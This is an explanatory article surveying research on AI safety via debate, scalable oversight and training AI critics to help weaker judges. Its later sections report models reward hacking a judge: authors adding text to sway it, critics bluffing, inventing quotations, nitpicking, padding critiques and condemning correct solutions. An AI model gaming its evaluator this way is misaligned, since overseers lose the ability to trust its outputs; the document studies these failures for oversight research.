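Human judges have limited time, so the amount they must read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly.

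They bound it with a protocol like the one in which the author writes everything out. The author records the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the critic names a faulty one. The judge reads which step the critic named, then that step's result and its two inputs. Naming one of *s* steps takes log₂ *s* bits, so the judge reads at most

log₂ *s* + 3

bits. For 1,024 steps this is 13. For a trillion steps it is about 43.

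Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of an input of length *n*, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits. The researchers put the number at around 20 for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but that is the lower bound, and a complex problem could need several times as many.

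Even several times 20 bits is very little to read. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find the faulty step and obfuscated arguments never arise. The judge must also understand the few bits it reads, which may take much longer than reading them.

### Questioning a single model

Often there is only one model and a person deciding whether to believe it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) analyses this case. The arrangement resembles consultancy, except that the person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim. The person rejects the claim if it fails any check or if time runs out. Clarifying questions don't count as evidence.

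In their example, an organiser checks whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model is. Zhang and colleagues prove that such checks can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below any chosen level. But each extra check gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

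If one of 20 requirements is broken, a random check misses it 95 percent of the time, and the organiser needs 59 passed random checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5 percent. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99 percent of the time, a sound schedule would pass all 59 only about 55 percent of the time. Checking all 20 requirements once would be quicker, and a good critic would be quicker still because it could name the conflict.

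Random checks work much better when each one tests the whole claim. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of 0s and 1s and compare the results. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so five independent checks leave at most about a 3 percent chance of missing the error. Zhang and colleagues leave it to whoever applies their work to supply checks with a known chance of catching an error, and nobody has such checks for most essays and research papers.

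### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one for an AI system trained with debate. In their paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the sketch as combining theory with experiments, and say that it still has many holes to fill. Their own theorem is that if training reaches an equilibrium of the debate game, the author answers all but a small share of questions correctly. To get from there to a safe system, a case needs several further premises:

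1. **Training actually reaches such an equilibrium.** The theorem describes how well-trained models would behave, and training may not produce them. The author's average score gives some evidence, since it can't reach a known level if the author often lies and the critic responds well.
2. **True answers have stable arguments.** The author must be able to find these arguments and to answer every part of them itself. Otherwise training will punish it for telling the truth.
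3. **The system stays honest in use.** The guarantee covers the kinds of questions that the models met in training, and a deployed system may meet others or change as it learns.
4. **The setting can tolerate some wrong answers.** An average guarantee permits rare mistakes, and one mistake could be very costly. The protocol by Li and colleagues does better here, but only if somebody runs enough debates on the question that matters.
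5. **The judge is right about the point that reaches it.** The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth. Doubly-efficient debate allows for judgements that vary at random, but if most people make the same mistake about a claim, the debaters will learn to exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the problems still to solve.

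## Whether critiques help a weaker judge decide correctly

The theory of debate assumes a judge who rules correctly on the last disputed point. To test real judges, researchers show people or weaker models a stronger model's answer and ask whether it is right. A critique helps if judges who read it label more answers correctly than judges who read only the answer, or the answer with a one-sided defence.

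How useful a critique appears depends on what it is compared with. A judge of the cyclist's argument might read only the five steps, the steps with the author's explanation of why they are sound, or the steps with an objection to step 3. If the explanation misleads the judge, the objection will look useful by comparison, even if the judge does no better with it than with the five steps alone.

None of the experiments below trained models on the judge's verdicts.

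### Hidden evidence and forced false advocacy

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
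|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Some of this gain must have come from the quotations, which would help a judge who hadn't read the story even if neither debater criticised the other. The most common reason people judged a debate wrongly, in 67 percent of cases, was that the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

Consultancy was also a weak comparison, because the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time, whereas a model in ordinary use gives its own best answer. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would score 50 percent, however capable the consultant was.

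Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, six of which had no evidence hidden from the judge. Debate generally beat consultancy, but on those six tasks it mostly lost its advantage over letting the judge answer unaided. On the text-only tasks among the six, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

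Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. With no opponent, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. An opponent made them much better at spotting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Because the model chose correctly on 84 percent of the text-only questions, an opponent that makes the judge reject another 5 percent of the right answers must also expose another 26 percent of the wrong ones to keep accuracy the same. Overall, judges were no more accurate with an opponent than without one.

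### Critiques of answers the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) avoids both problems. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, and no model has to defend a position it rejects. A model called the author solves a problem, and a critic decides whether to agree with the solution. After two rounds of speeches, the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the comparison condition, the author defends its solution and there is no critic.

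The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning about grids. It scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for identifying right solutions and the F1 for identifying wrong ones. This measure penalises a judge that accepts every solution. When 60.8 percent of solutions are right, such a judge scores only 37.8 percent.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain over one-sided defence (points) | Judge checks, defence only | Judge checks, debate |
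|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns give the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. Debate clearly helped in three pairings, but the differences in the other two could be due to chance. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points because the judge did better with the one-sided defence.

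In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. A critic could give the judge something definite to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. When the critics were wrong, they had mostly endorsed a wrong solution rather than invented a flaw. They invented flaws less often than Claude did in the repeated-review experiments, perhaps because they were free to agree with the solution.

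### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only under two conditions:

- The critic is better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is with the solution alone.
- The judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check, instead of repeating it as testimony.

The critic had a clear advantage over the judge in the three pairings where debate helped. Debate achieved nothing in the smaller Qwen pairing, where the critic's advantage was only 0.7 points, or in the gpt-oss pairing, where the critic was slightly worse than the judge. The stronger model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in every pairing, so this did not predict where debate would help. Debate can fail even when finding a flaw is easier than avoiding one, because the judge may find the flaw just as easily as the critic.

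There is weaker evidence for the condition that the judge must check the critique. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If the critic is no better than the judge, even a judge that checks everything has little to gain from the critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

In their rewritten account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell less, from 0.903 to 0.564, although it checked far less often. The problems that a critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would explain part of both falls, but they suspect that the judges are mostly rubber-stamping the critic's view.

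That would fit the May results, in which judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics. A judge that is only as accurate as the critic adds little to the critic's own verdict. People need a judge only when they don't trust the critic, so the judge has to be able to detect the critic's mistakes.

### Compared with the answer alone

The June version adds three sets of mathematics problems, for a total of eight combinations of models and subject. The figures are macro-F1.

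| Subject | Judge | Answer alone | With defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
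| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight when they compare debate with a one-sided defence by the answer's author. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, debate succeeds in only four, because gpt-oss-20B did as well on mathematics without any speeches. The one-sided defence lowered all three judges' mathematics scores by 7 to 11 points, so part of debate's apparent gain there came from undoing that damage.

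A reader commenting on the June version objected that macro-F1 gives higher scores to any format in which the judge's verdicts are more evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. Accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successes and by at most 1.5 points in the other three, where the change could be due to chance. They also calculated that differences in how often judges say "correct" would explain only about one point of the 14-point gain on code.

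The same reader said that a critic who may agree with the author is part of a grading system, not an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format isn't adversarial. The results still show that critiques can help a judge, but they provide less evidence about the kind of debate the theorems describe.

They also provide little evidence about cross-model critique, because the same model is both author and critic in every pairing and the judge comes from the same family. Since models tend to be worst at checking their own answers, a critic from another family might have a larger advantage over the judge. Elasky and colleagues said in June that they would run a cross-family test, but neither version reports one.

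### Extra rounds and rebuttals

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the three pairings that benefited in May, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as those who read the full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time. In the June figures, the weakest judge did worse on mathematics with rebuttals than without.

Earlier experiments also found no clear benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between one turn and three. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds. The accuracy of weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo fell significantly after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed about the same. Human judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read the transcript.

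Extra rounds help more in the theorems because the judge rules only on the last small point. The judges in these experiments read the whole transcript, so extra rounds gave them more to sort through. For labelling answers, one solution, one critique and one verdict seem to work as well as more rounds, with less computation.

### People and models as judges of the same debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people and eight models as judges of debates about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, in three short turns each. Judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic, such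 as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be chance. The study divided 507 people among five conditions, and the percentages fit groups of about 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the two final scores are not clearly different. The evidence for debate is the improvement within its group, which started ten points lower than the consultancy group.

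Voting helped more than discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Groups that discussed the debate afterwards did not become any more accurate.

The results for models were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
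| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was just short of significance (p = 0.068), but its similar loss after consultancy was significant. The paper's title overstates the contrast with people. The five larger models finished far ahead of the people, and most of them had little room to improve.

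Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false general beliefs. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The judge was supposed to answer from its assigned perspective but change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its answer may therefore have been playing its assigned role rather than failing to recognise a strong argument.

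### Rhetoric and deference

A debate can also sway people for reasons unrelated to the truth. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or lean on an early impression. Verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right.

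The researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. They also didn't test how people judged without a debate or after hearing a single advocate, so the study doesn't show that debate is more vulnerable than those alternatives. Only 30 percent of judges correctly identified the rewritten side, and they chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges.

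People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the side accusing the real culprit always spoke first in the same two, so those two stories may have been easier.

A judge's opinion of the model also matters. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was usually right, then had them question it about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong, but didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy. Across both groups, people were right 71 percent of the time, less than the 75 percent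 they would have scored by accepting all the model's answers.

In a second study, this deference persisted when people researched a model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

### As the judge falls further behind

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They rated models as judges and as debaters using Elo, the system from chess. The probability that an overseer rated *G* succeeds against an opponent rated *H* is

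1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, but debaters' ratings were about the same regardless of their capability. This is encouraging because it suggests that improving the judge helps even against strong debaters.

Engels and colleagues then projected the chance of successful oversight if the system under oversight were 400 points ahead in general ability. The projection comes from extending fitted lines rather than from debates at that gap. It gives 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for three other games, such as spotting a backdoor in a program. The debate figure is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

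### What task, judge and prior belief explain

Hidden evidence accounts for much of the gain that Khan and colleagues found, but not for the gains on code and puzzles, where the judge could see everything. Those tasks instead let the judge check claims directly, by working through a failing input or comparing a proposed rule with a grid. To check a claim about aviation policy in the 1970s, the judge has little besides its own knowledge.

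Starting beliefs explain some of the difference between people and models, because people who begin below 50 percent have much more room to improve than a model that begins at 92 percent. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 started within half a percentage point of each other, judged debates on the same claims and moved in opposite directions.

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, because a much weaker judge can't follow the arguments and an equally able one has little to learn from them. This fits the losses of Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 in the 2024 experiments, but not the results for the people in their own study, who improved even though they were presumably further behind the debaters than any of the models.

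The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results on code either. The larger Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, yet only the Qwen judge benefited. The critic's advantage at spotting wrong solutions fits the results better, but it doesn't explain why gpt-oss-20B checked so much less after receiving a critique. None of these studies had people judge the same programs and puzzles, so it is unclear whether a critic would make people check more or less.

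## What happens to critics that are trained to win

Training can make a critic better only at whatever earns it a reward, which may not be writing good objections. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a training program adjusts it to make attempts like the highest-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to raise its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

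OpenAI trained CriticGPT using human ratings, which are slow to collect. Newer methods calculate the critic's reward automatically. Most reward the critic for reaching the right verdict, improving the author's answer or persuading a judge.

### How each reward can spoil the objections

A critic that is rewarded for the right verdict could earn full reward on the cyclist's argument by writing "incorrect, because step 4 is wrong". *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes this problem. A verdict has only two possible values, so a bad critique can easily be right by luck, whereas a solution with a wrong step rarely ends in the right answer. The paper's remedy is to have a model revise the answer several times using the critique, and to score the critique by how many of the revisions are correct.

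Rewarding improvement has a different weakness. If the critic writes "check your work" and the author then fixes step 3, the critic gets the credit, although the author might have found the mistake just by looking again. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards feedback only if it identifies a real weakness, the author acts on it, and the revision improves in that respect.

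A critic that is rewarded for persuading a judge can earn that reward by objecting to any step the judge can be convinced is wrong, even if the step is correct. It also has a reason to keep objecting after the other model has fixed a real mistake.

A critic can still exploit its reward when the reward is based on comparing its objections with those of human reviewers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers first rewarded a model for covering the points that people had made, and it learned to write far too many critiques. They then used F1, which also penalises extra points. Late in a long training run, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse.

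### Training for usefulness

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, show that rewarding a critic for improvement can leave it poor at fixing wrong answers or at protecting right ones. Their critic judges another model's answer and gives advice, and that model then revises. When they rewarded the critic for correct revised answers, it learned to protect right answers but did little to fix wrong ones. When they gave it 1 point for each wrong answer fixed and 0.2 for each right answer preserved, it fixed more wrong answers but did less to stop the other model changing right answers to wrong ones.

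For example, suppose 600 of an author's 1,000 answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If the critic objects to all of them, the author corrects 100 wrong answers but changes 150 right ones to wrong. A critic rewarded for correct final answers therefore does better by approving everything. Under the other scheme, objecting to everything gains the critic 100 points and loses it only 30, so it gains 70 points overall even though fewer answers end up right.

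Xi and colleagues found that each of these rewards improved the critic's judgement of either right answers or wrong ones while making it worse at the other. They therefore train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for a correct verdict. In the second, it earns

1 if the revised answer is right + 0.2 if the verdict is right,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model that the first stage produced.

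The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of mathematics problems. The author and critic both use Qwen2.5-7B as their base model. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic only for the revised answer.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Trained to imitate example critiques | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 |
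| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

On MATH, 85 percent of verdicts were correct with Critique-RL and 71 percent with CTRL. The separate first stage is less important than this gap suggests. In tests with a smaller model, leaving it out lowered the score by only one point on MATH and about three on AQuA, probably because the second stage also rewards correct verdicts. Both stages need an answer key.

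### Naming one failure that someone can check

In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic has to name one specific failure in the author's work, such as a false statement in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside validator then checks that point. If the failure is real, the critic wins. Otherwise the author wins. Objecting to step 4 of the cyclist's argument would earn the critic nothing, however confident it sounded.

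Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies, with Wikipedia as the standard. The share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent but needed 5.7 times as many checks. On programming tasks, the average score of an already capable model rose from 55.1 to 56.6, while a method that ran about forty times as many tests reached 55.9.

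The critic has to keep learning along with the author. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its programming tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, and its later tests were mostly minor variations on earlier ones. The share stayed above 39 percent for a critic that kept training. The base-rate effect would explain some decline as the author improved, but the author improved less against the frozen critic than against the one that kept training, so the frozen critic's repetitive tests must explain at least part of the drop.

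When a smaller model wrote the biographies, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic, at 82.5 percent, than with the critic that kept learning, at 81.7 percent. The smaller model reached the higher percentage by writing less. Its biographies had about 18 correct facts each with the frozen critic, compared with about 22 with the other critic.

Even late in training, about 60 percent of the facts that the critic challenged in biographies were correct. These mistaken objections did little harm because the validator rejected them. When the researchers replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the author ended up slightly less accurate than before training. The method therefore depends on a reliable way to check objections, whereas debate is meant to work without one.

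### Learning from a weaker critic

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, ask whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's criticism. They first tested this without any training. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, correctly followed 61.6 percent of a set of precise instructions. This rose to 72.1 percent after it revised its answers using criticism from a much smaller Phi-4 model. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. The comparison doesn't include the strong model revising without a critic, so some of the improvement could come from revision alone.

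The researchers then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already read the criticism. Its accuracy on the instructions rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent. On 121 science questions, the accuracy of a different pair of models rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent during training, then fell to 39.3 percent by the end.

Bad criticism could lower the strong model's accuracy. The researchers took critiques that had led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one, and reused them on its other attempts at the same question. With four attempts per science question, the model got at least one right 68.2 percent of the time, compared with 74.8 percent without criticism. The training method therefore keeps a critique only if it is relevant and the revised answer is correct. Someone has to know the right answer to apply this filter, even though the weak critic doesn't, so the experiment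 doesn't show that weak critics can supervise work that nobody can check.

### Training against a weaker judge

Debate is for questions with no answer key, where a judge has to provide the reward. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most thorough test so far of training models through debate, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. It could solve about 67 percent of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

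The author writes a solution, the critic writes one critique, and the judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The author's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training in which the judge saw only the solution, and with training on the true answers.

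| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, and it made a bigger difference after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the author's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained text that served to sway the judge rather than solve the problem. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. In real use, this stability would matter more than two extra points of accuracy, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop training.

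The team measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)),

where *TP* is the number of right answers the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts and *FN* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores about 0. The score fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

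There are two reasons for caution. The statistics treat several attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the two-point difference look more certain than it is, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained the debating model at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve the author's solutions. Slower learning alone could delay reward hacking, and the paper doesn't report a run without a critic at the lower rate.

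### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections were good, pointing out steps the author had skipped or not justified. Others were nitpicks about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real.

The reward makes this behaviour hard to avoid. If the solution is right and all eight votes accept it, the critic gets no reward, but a nitpick that changes one vote earns it 0.125. One version of the prompt included instructions to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. A critic with that prompt ended up behaving just like one instructed to make the strongest case against the author.

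Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long ones. Accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising critiques longer than a set limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, but the author's accuracy remained stable. They think a critic trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

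A word limit also restricts honest critics. Fifty words are enough to object to step 3 of the cyclist's argument, but may be too few to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, worry that the limit could keep the critic from making substantive points and cause the judge to miss subtle flaws.

Some researchers are less worried about the critic's honesty. After training, they keep only the author model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible regardless of the facts, and accept that it may lie as long as the author model improves. That makes sense if the aim is a better author model, but such a critic would be of little use to someone who wants to read its critiques, because it objects to right and wrong solutions alike.

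Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the critic could learn to tell the truth persuasively. They kept the author fixed and trained only the critic, using the answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. It also had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, so showing that one step was wrong wasn't enough to decide the verdict.

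### When the judge is weaker still

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words. Without a critic, the author learned to exploit this judge even sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the author reply to it helped further, raising accuracy nearly to the level of the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge had gained nothing from replies, much like the judges in the experiments without training.

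The critic's objections were poor. It mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and most of its valid points were about copying mistakes. The author's replies also became more forceful. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read both sides.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a less reassuring one, also from 2026, in which a Qwen3-30B model learned to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

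An author can still learn from a judge that rejects most right answers. If the judge accepts 20 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones, a right answer is twice as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. The danger is that the two rates could converge, or that the author could find an easier way to win than being right.

The two experiments differed in how hard the problems were and how long the critic could reason. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little left to learn as author or critic. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team had to handicap the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team used harder problems, which left both author and critic room to improve, and let the critic reason privately at any length before writing a short critique. A critic that faces mostly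 correct solutions and has little time to think will rarely find a true objection, so false ones are its main way to win. The experiments also used different models, judges and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

### Choosing the best critique instead of training

Because training runs are expensive, the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated them more cheaply in 2026. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model judged every pair of solution and critique. The researchers could then imitate a better-trained author by taking ten solutions and keeping the one the judge rated highest, and a better-trained critic by taking ten critiques and keeping the most damaging one. This is called best-of-N selection.

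When the judge saw only the solutions to programming problems, choosing the solutions it liked best lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique removed this effect, but choosing the most damaging critique made almost no further difference on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. Letting the author reply improved results on the programming problems and visual puzzles but worsened them on the proofs, where giving the author more room to think worked better than debate. There were too few questions to rule out a small benefit from better critics.

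Stronger critiques did help on half of the ten programming problems, apparently because they more often gave a specific case where the program fails. But these cases can contain errors, as one of the group's own examples shows. The program uses a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. The winning critique tests a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row, and gives the right answer as 4, whereas the formula gives 6. The judge sided with the critique completely. The critique was right that the program fails, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk needs one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other.

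In a follow-up, one of the researchers found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a great deal, while relying on the most damaging critique mostly did not. The most damaging critique may have stood out because of a quirk in the judge, and averaging reduces the effect of such quirks.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that a frozen critic was no better than no critic. Wu and colleagues also got worse results from a frozen critic. The results probably differ because best-of-N selection treats each question separately, whereas an author in training can learn from thousands of questions what a fixed critic tends to miss, and apply it to new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that tricks for swaying a judge carry over particularly well, because the judge's weaknesses are much the same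 on every question.

### Prover-estimator training that taught the models little

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, in which the critic estimates the probability of each part of the author's claim. They used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, questions about long reading passages, and a stronger model as the judge.

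Neither the critic nor the author learned much. Training penalised the critic by (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is its estimated probability that the claim is true, and *y* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. This penalty fluctuated without lasting improvement. In a sample debate, the critic's estimates were all close to 50 percent, although it had access to the passage. The author's behaviour barely changed during training, and the parts it proposed often had little to do with the original claim.

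Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models will learn to follow them, and they say the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish the second claim, because it used small models and short debates, which they list among its limitations, and the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. A critic that can't understand a claim should say 50 percent, and an author that knows no more than the critic will then gain nothing on average, so the protocol could do little with models this small. Guan and Hou also say that their results don't refute the theory.

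### Critics that share the author's weights

Almost none of these experiments test cross-model critique. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for author and critic, partly because separate weights would have doubled the memory required. Xi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Guan and Hou each started their author and critic from a single model. Jin and colleagues used a larger and a smaller model from one family.

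A critic that starts out as a copy of the author has the same gaps in its knowledge, and training it to win doesn't supply the facts that both lack. When it can't find the real flaw, it can still earn a reward by convincing the judge that a false one is real. A critic from another developer might find more real flaws and so have less need to bluff, but it might also be better at exploiting the judge.
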